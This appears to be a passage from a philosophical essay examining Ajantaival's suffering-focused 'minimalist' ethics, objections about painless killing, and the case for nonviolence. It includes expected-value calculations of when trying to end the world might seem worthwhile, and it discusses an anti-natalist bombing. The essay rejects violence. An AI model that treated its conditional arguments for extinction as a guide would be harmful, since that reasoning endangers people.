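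A strict Epicurean might deny that death is either worse or better for the child than living on. Epicurus reasoned that the dead no longer exist, so death can't be bad for them. *Is it Possible to Be Better Off Dead?*, a paper on physician-assisted suicide, applies this argument to the common assumption that some people would benefit from dying. By the same reasoning, death can't be better for someone who no longer exists, so the murderer hasn't benefited the child. This would answer Mathers, but it would also mean that euthanasia never benefits a patient in agony. It is also doubtful that a minimalist can use the argument, because the comparison of −30 with −80 is between a shorter life and a longer one, and doesn't require the child to exist after death. On a minimalist view, the longer life contains more that is bad and nothing that makes up for it.

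Calling the child's death "less bad" instead of "good", as Vinding prefers, doesn't help either. The ranking of the two outcomes stays the same, and Mathers found that ranking repugnant.

The most substantial reply is that rival views do worse. Vinding pointed out that a classical utilitarian would also think it better for the child to drown, other things being equal, if the rest of the child's life would contain slightly more suffering than happiness. Vinding then imagined a group that forces people into machines which give them enormous bliss and then torture them to death. If the bliss outweighs the torture, a classical utilitarian must say that the group has benefited its victims. Or suppose we could rescue someone from extreme suffering and leave them with an untroubled life. A classical utilitarian would have to leave them in agony if enough bliss would follow, even though the sufferer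 would give anything for it to stop.

The torture cases are at least as disturbing as Mathers's example, and they show that offsetting views can also be wrong about what is good for a person. But they don't make the minimalist verdict any easier to accept, and that verdict applies far more widely. On an offsetting view, death benefits only people whose remaining lives would be bad overall. An offsetting theorist can say, as most people want to, that the murderer of a child with a happy life ahead took something of great value from the child, while an experientialist minimalist can't say this about any child.

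Vinding also noted that a minimalist can believe in duties or rights. Rights would help most against Mathers's objection, because one can wrong someone without leaving them worse off, as when a man reads a friend's diary and the friend never finds out. A minimalist who believes in rights can say that the killers wronged the children, even if a longer life would have contained more suffering. But Ajantaival's essay sets rights aside. On the pure view it defends, the murders were bad only because of any fear or pain the children felt and the effects on others.

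## Why Ajantaival argues for nonviolence in practice

Question C is whether minimalists should try to bring about an empty world, which they consider better than any world with trouble in it, by force if necessary. Ajantaival's answer is no. Nobody will ever have a button like the one in question B. Real minimalists have little power, live among people who would resist them, and could make things much worse by trying.

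### Why an ideal world is a poor guide

Ajantaival thinks people usually get from B to C through utopianism, which means choosing an ideal end state and making it the goal of their actions. He grants that it has some uses. Fernando and colleagues found in 2018 that people who imagine their ideal society see more flaws in the present one and become more willing to help bring it closer to the ideal. But he describes four ways utopianism misleads consequentialists.

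The best imaginable world may not be the best thing to aim for. Someone with a tiny chance of reaching it and a large chance of causing a disaster on the way would do better to work on preventing disasters. When consequentialists say that the end justifies the means, "the end" refers to all the consequences of an act, whereas utopians tend to think that reaching their goal would justify whatever it takes. If someone emptied the world through a century of war, a consequentialist would have to count the war among the consequences.

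A plan can also depend on everyone going along with it, so what a united society should do is often a bad guide to what a small group should do with the influence it has. Ajantaival agrees that the world should ideally shut its factory farms. But a small minority that tried to shut them by violence would probably fail and turn more powerful people against its cause.

The fourth mistake is to give special importance to solving a problem completely. In *Proportion dominance*, Bartels (2006) found that people preferred saving 225 out of 300 lives (75%) to saving 230 out of 920 (25%), even though the second option saves five more. On reflection, most people agreed that one ought to save more lives. Ajantaival suspects that the same bias makes abolishing all suffering on Earth attractive, because that would be a complete success, when it may matter far more to stop suffering from spreading beyond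 Earth.

A careful minimalist could avoid all four mistakes and still calculate that ending the world was worth trying, so the case against trying has to come from the calculation itself. In principle, Ajantaival wants minimalists to compare acts by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Nobody can do this for the whole future, so he recommends looking at factors that tend to go with less suffering in the long run. These factors, which he takes from Magnus Vinding's book *Reasoned Politics*, include greater cooperation, wider and more impartial concern for suffering, and a greater ability to achieve shared aims.

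### Gains from compromise

Nearly everyone wants less suffering, other things being equal, but hardly anyone wants an empty world. Minimalists who work towards emptiness will therefore make enemies of almost everybody, while those who try to prevent the worst outcomes will find allies. They can also bargain, for instance by agreeing to stop opposing space settlement in return for strict safeguards against creating suffering there, which may require the other side to give up very little.

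Ajantaival quotes the anonymous *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* (2015), which argues that minimalists have more to gain from such a bargain than from preventing the future altogether. For them, the difference between no future and a decent one is much smaller than the difference between a decent future and an awful one. To see why this matters, suppose that no future contains 0 units of suffering, a decent future 10 and an awful future 10,000. Preventing a decent future saves 10 units. Moving one percentage point of probability from the awful future to the decent one saves

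0.01 × (10,000 − 10) = 99.9

which is about ten times as much.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because someone who prevented every future would prevent the awful one too. Say that the awful future has a 5% chance and the decent one a 95% chance. The expected suffering is then

(0.05 × 10,000) + (0.95 × 10) = 509.5

and a button that was certain to work would save all of it. Real attempts are different because they are very unlikely to succeed and may backfire. An attempt with one chance in a thousand of success would save about 0.5 units in expectation. If the fear and conflict it caused also raised the chance of the awful future by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would add about 1 unit, and so do more harm than good.

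With other numbers, trying to end the world would be the better option. Ajantaival's "no" therefore depends on the empirical premises that such attempts would almost certainly fail, that failure would be dangerous, and that cooperation can make awful futures less likely. I expect most people would find these premises plausible, but they are not part of minimalism itself.

### What might follow human extinction

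Giving "no future" a value of 0 also assumes that nothing would come afterwards. Ajantaival draws on Knutsson for several reasons to doubt this. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, many of whom suffer badly, and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient beings on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again and might eventually form a civilisation that settled space and caused more suffering than we would have. Civilisations elsewhere might also take over parts of the universe that we could have reached, and we don't know whether they would be kinder than us.

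Ajantaival adds that a humanity able and willing to end all suffering on Earth might also prevent suffering elsewhere. Getting better at ending life here painlessly might therefore give us more reason to continue existing.

Knutsson gives two reasons why extinction might reduce suffering. It would stop humans from multiplying suffering by settling space, and if all sentient life on Earth died, the planet might become uninhabitable before a new civilisation had time to evolve. Ajantaival accepts that human settlers could spread wild-animal suffering to other planets. Ignorance is thus a reason not to assume that either extinction or survival would reduce suffering. Ajantaival concludes only that it would be premature to call extinction desirable. He recommends improving the lives that will exist anyway, which is worthwhile whether or not extinction would reduce suffering.

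Knutsson also describes a more unusual argument, in which someone deciding whether to kill everyone could treat their choice as evidence of how similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. If this person kills to promote their values, they should expect more of those agents to do things that this person would deplore. In a large enough universe, this could outweigh anything the person achieved on Earth. The argument works only on decision theories that consider what a choice is evidence of as well as what it causes.

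### Risks of astronomical suffering

Ajantaival thinks a minimalist's best practical aim is probably to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. He cites other researchers who claim that such outcomes are not extremely unlikely, that they involve more suffering in expectation than exists today, and that few people work on preventing them. If these claims are right, s-risks dominate the calculation, as the 10,000 units did above.

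The risk of extreme future suffering is a reason for nonviolence because conflict could help bring such suffering about. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, calls conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor, citing cases such as an escalating war between global powers with potent technology. Ajantaival likewise fears a future of ruthless competition that brings out hatred, vengeance and sadism. Many of the proposed remedies depend on rivals working together, for example to govern space or avoid an arms race in artificial intelligence. A group that tried to empty the world by force would make such cooperation harder, and would also discredit concern for suffering among the people whose help is needed.

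This seems right for any attempt that fails or is discovered, but it is less clear for one that succeeds completely, since nobody would be left to fight over it. There, Ajantaival has to rely on the fact that nobody could be confident of such a success or of what would follow it.

### Norms against killing

Similar reasons apply to killing one person. On the pure view, a painless death is no worse for the victim, so Ajantaival appeals to the effects on everyone else. In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics* (2021), he warns against treating these effects as a lesser kind of value. They count on the same scale as suffering itself and can easily be larger than anything within the person's own life. For example, if a teacher will suffer 50 units but spare her pupils 80, her life is well worth protecting, even on a view that counts only suffering.

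Some people will cause or undergo more suffering than they prevent, and Ajantaival relies on norms to protect them. If people could kill whenever they judged that a life was going badly, everyone would have reason to be afraid. A general respect for life and autonomy allows people to make plans and to speak out against abuses of power. It also guards against rulers who think they know what is best for others. Ajantaival says such rule has tended to end in suffering for the masses. These norms are hard to rebuild, so weakening them to prevent one person's suffering is seldom worth it.

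Ajantaival compares the resulting principle with *ahimsa*, which many Jains and Buddhists follow by trying never to hurt another being in word or deed. Ahimsa, as he describes it, concerns only the hurt a person causes. A minimalist consequentialist cares about all hurt, whoever causes it, and so might have to hurt someone to prevent a greater hurt. Ajantaival points out that offsetting views allow this too, and that they also allow hurting some people to create enough happiness for others. This difference is real but doesn't help the minimalist object to painless killing, which by definition hurts nobody at the time. Unlike a follower of ahimsa, who simply refuses to kill, the minimalist has to justify refusing by its effects.

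Ajantaival thinks that refusing violence has to become part of a person's character. People easily persuade themselves that their own case is an exception, and a rule that allows killing whenever it would do more good offers no protection against someone who misjudges that good. He therefore recommends "pragmatically absolute" nonviolence, which allows practically no exceptions because he expects this to have the best consequences. This isn't quite pacifism. He quotes David Pearce, who stops just short of being a pacifist and accepts that violence may occasionally be unavoidable.

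Ajantaival also cites *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan as evidence that nonviolent movements are often more effective than violent ones. They compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports lower success rates for revolutions since 2010, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones and only 8% of violent ones succeeding. The figures don't prove that nonviolence caused the difference, since movements may turn to violence when their chances are already poor. They also cover movements that sought to bring down governments or win independence, usually with many supporters, so they are weak evidence about a tiny group whose aim almost nobody shares.

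### Whether good character answers the objection

Philosophers call this kind of position indirect act-utilitarianism. On this view, an act's consequences still make it right or wrong, but people usually do better by following rules and developing good character than by calculating consequences each time. Knutsson gives three reasons why this doesn't answer the world destruction argument.

The most basic objection is that the theory still makes it right to kill everyone whenever that would have the best results, even if a person of good character would never do it. Ajantaival can't deny this, but he can reply that question C is about what anyone should try to do, and that the conditions under which killing everyone would be right never seem to arise. Critics who think it would be wicked even under those conditions won't be satisfied, just as Bensinger wasn't satisfied with cooperation as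 a reason for sparing a happy world.

Knutsson also points out that the best character may not be the same for everyone. If killing everyone really were the right act, it would probably be best for at least one person, such as a president or a dictator, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances. Ajantaival has a better answer here. Such a leader could easily misjudge the circumstances, and rivals who suspected what the leader was prepared to do might strike first, which is the kind of conflict that makes s-risks worse. But this is a forecast, and it could be false for some leader.

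The last reason is that many indirect utilitarians allow people to calculate consequences when the stakes are high enough, as they surely are when everyone's survival is at risk. Elsewhere in the book, Ajantaival likewise recommends following established rules in ordinary life, but analysing the consequences in rare, high-stakes situations where the rules conflict or could lead to much worse results. This is hard to reconcile with a practically absolute ban on violence. He could make killing an exception to this permission to calculate, because people are least trustworthy when they think the fate of the world depends on them, and because nobody could undo the mistake. I think this is the best defence of the ban, though it is again a claim about consequences.

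Knutsson emphasises that traditional utilitarians are in the same position. Both they and negative utilitarians can say that other people would sense something wrong with a person who was open to killing everyone, and that this would make it harder for that person to do good.

One of Ajantaival's readers doubted that ordinary virtues would restrain a negative utilitarian, because someone who has given up the ordinary view of happiness might also revise the ordinary view of kindness and come to see killing as mercy. Ajantaival replied that virtues and rights can be separate moral reasons, which wouldn't change to suit a theory about suffering, but the pure view excludes such reasons.

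In May 2025 a man who professed an anti-life ideology bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) reports that he said he had mental health problems, and that an influential figure in the online movement he followed denounced the attack. Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025) explains that efilists think it would be ethically better for all sentient life to cease, because life involves suffering. This is close to the conclusion that critics draw from negative utilitarianism, but neither source mentions that theory or links the attack to Ajantaival's work. The bombing shows that a person can go from thinking life is bad to attacking strangers, so the worry about a gap between theory and practice has some basis. It doesn't show that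 violence follows from minimalism, or how often people who hold such views turn violent. By Ajantaival's standards the attack was wrong, since it caused injury and fear and made nobody's future safer. But his rule against violence can only restrain people who adopt it along with the theory.

### Whether anyone can know the long-run effects

So far the case has assumed that we can say something about which acts reduce suffering in the long run. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we may not be able to. An act such as promoting cooperation leads to less suffering overall on some reasonable ways of weighing the possible consequences and to more on others, and it would be arbitrary to pick one way over another. He means that we can't compare the totals at all, not that the good and bad effects cancel out. If they did cancel out, we could decide by the effects we can see.

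If this is right, it undermines the case for violence as much as the case for nonviolence, because nobody could claim that killing people would reduce suffering overall. But someone who cares only about total suffering would then have no reason to choose either, and a moral view that gives no reason to reject murder is hardly reassuring.

In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and an earlier essay, Vinding doubts that we are so ignorant but asks what would follow if we were. The earlier essay suggests giving some weight to a view that counts only the consequences we can realistically assess. Suppose someone is 95% convinced that all consequences count and 5% convinced of this narrower view. If the first view doesn't favor any option, they can follow the second, since the first gives them no reason not to. Vinding illustrates the idea with two simple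 models in which later consequences count for less. In one, 99% of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years, and in the other, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years.

This would preserve part of Ajantaival's case, because the fear, grief and conflict that violence causes are among the effects we can assess best. But new species and civilisations would take far longer than 10,000 years to evolve, so a minimalist who adopted either model would lose some of the reasons for doubting that extinction would reduce suffering. The remaining reasons would mostly concern other people's reactions and the danger of failure.

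The later essay turns to virtue. Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people. The general could stop them at once but has no idea how doing so would affect the whole future. A compassionate person would stop the torture anyway. The same approach can favour helping effectively, since it seems more compassionate to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save 10. Presumably a person of good character also wouldn't need to predict the long-term consequences before refusing to murder someone. This is a more natural reason not to murder than any in Ajantaival's essay, but it isn't available to someone who thinks consequences alone make acts right.

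Knutsson's 2025 paper also avoids utilitarianism, and argues from ideas about when it is acceptable to put others at risk. It is especially hard to justify exposing people to great harm when they haven't consented and someone else benefits. Knutsson thinks there would be nothing bad about a planet that stayed lifeless, but he holds that we should treat extinction through involuntary deaths much like any other mass death. Ten billion deaths would be worse than ten million because there are more of them, and explaining this doesn't require giving the species a separate value. So someone who sees no loss in an empty planet can still have a direct reason to oppose killing people.

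The same ideas count against preserving humanity by any means necessary. If people now alive secure their own survival in a way that exposes future beings to extreme suffering, they impose a risk on others partly for their own benefit. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it. Preventing great wars would qualify, and so might helping victims of aggression defend themselves, which could make such wars less rewarding to start. A strict pacifist would object if that meant arming them, but Pearce's near-pacifism could allow it.
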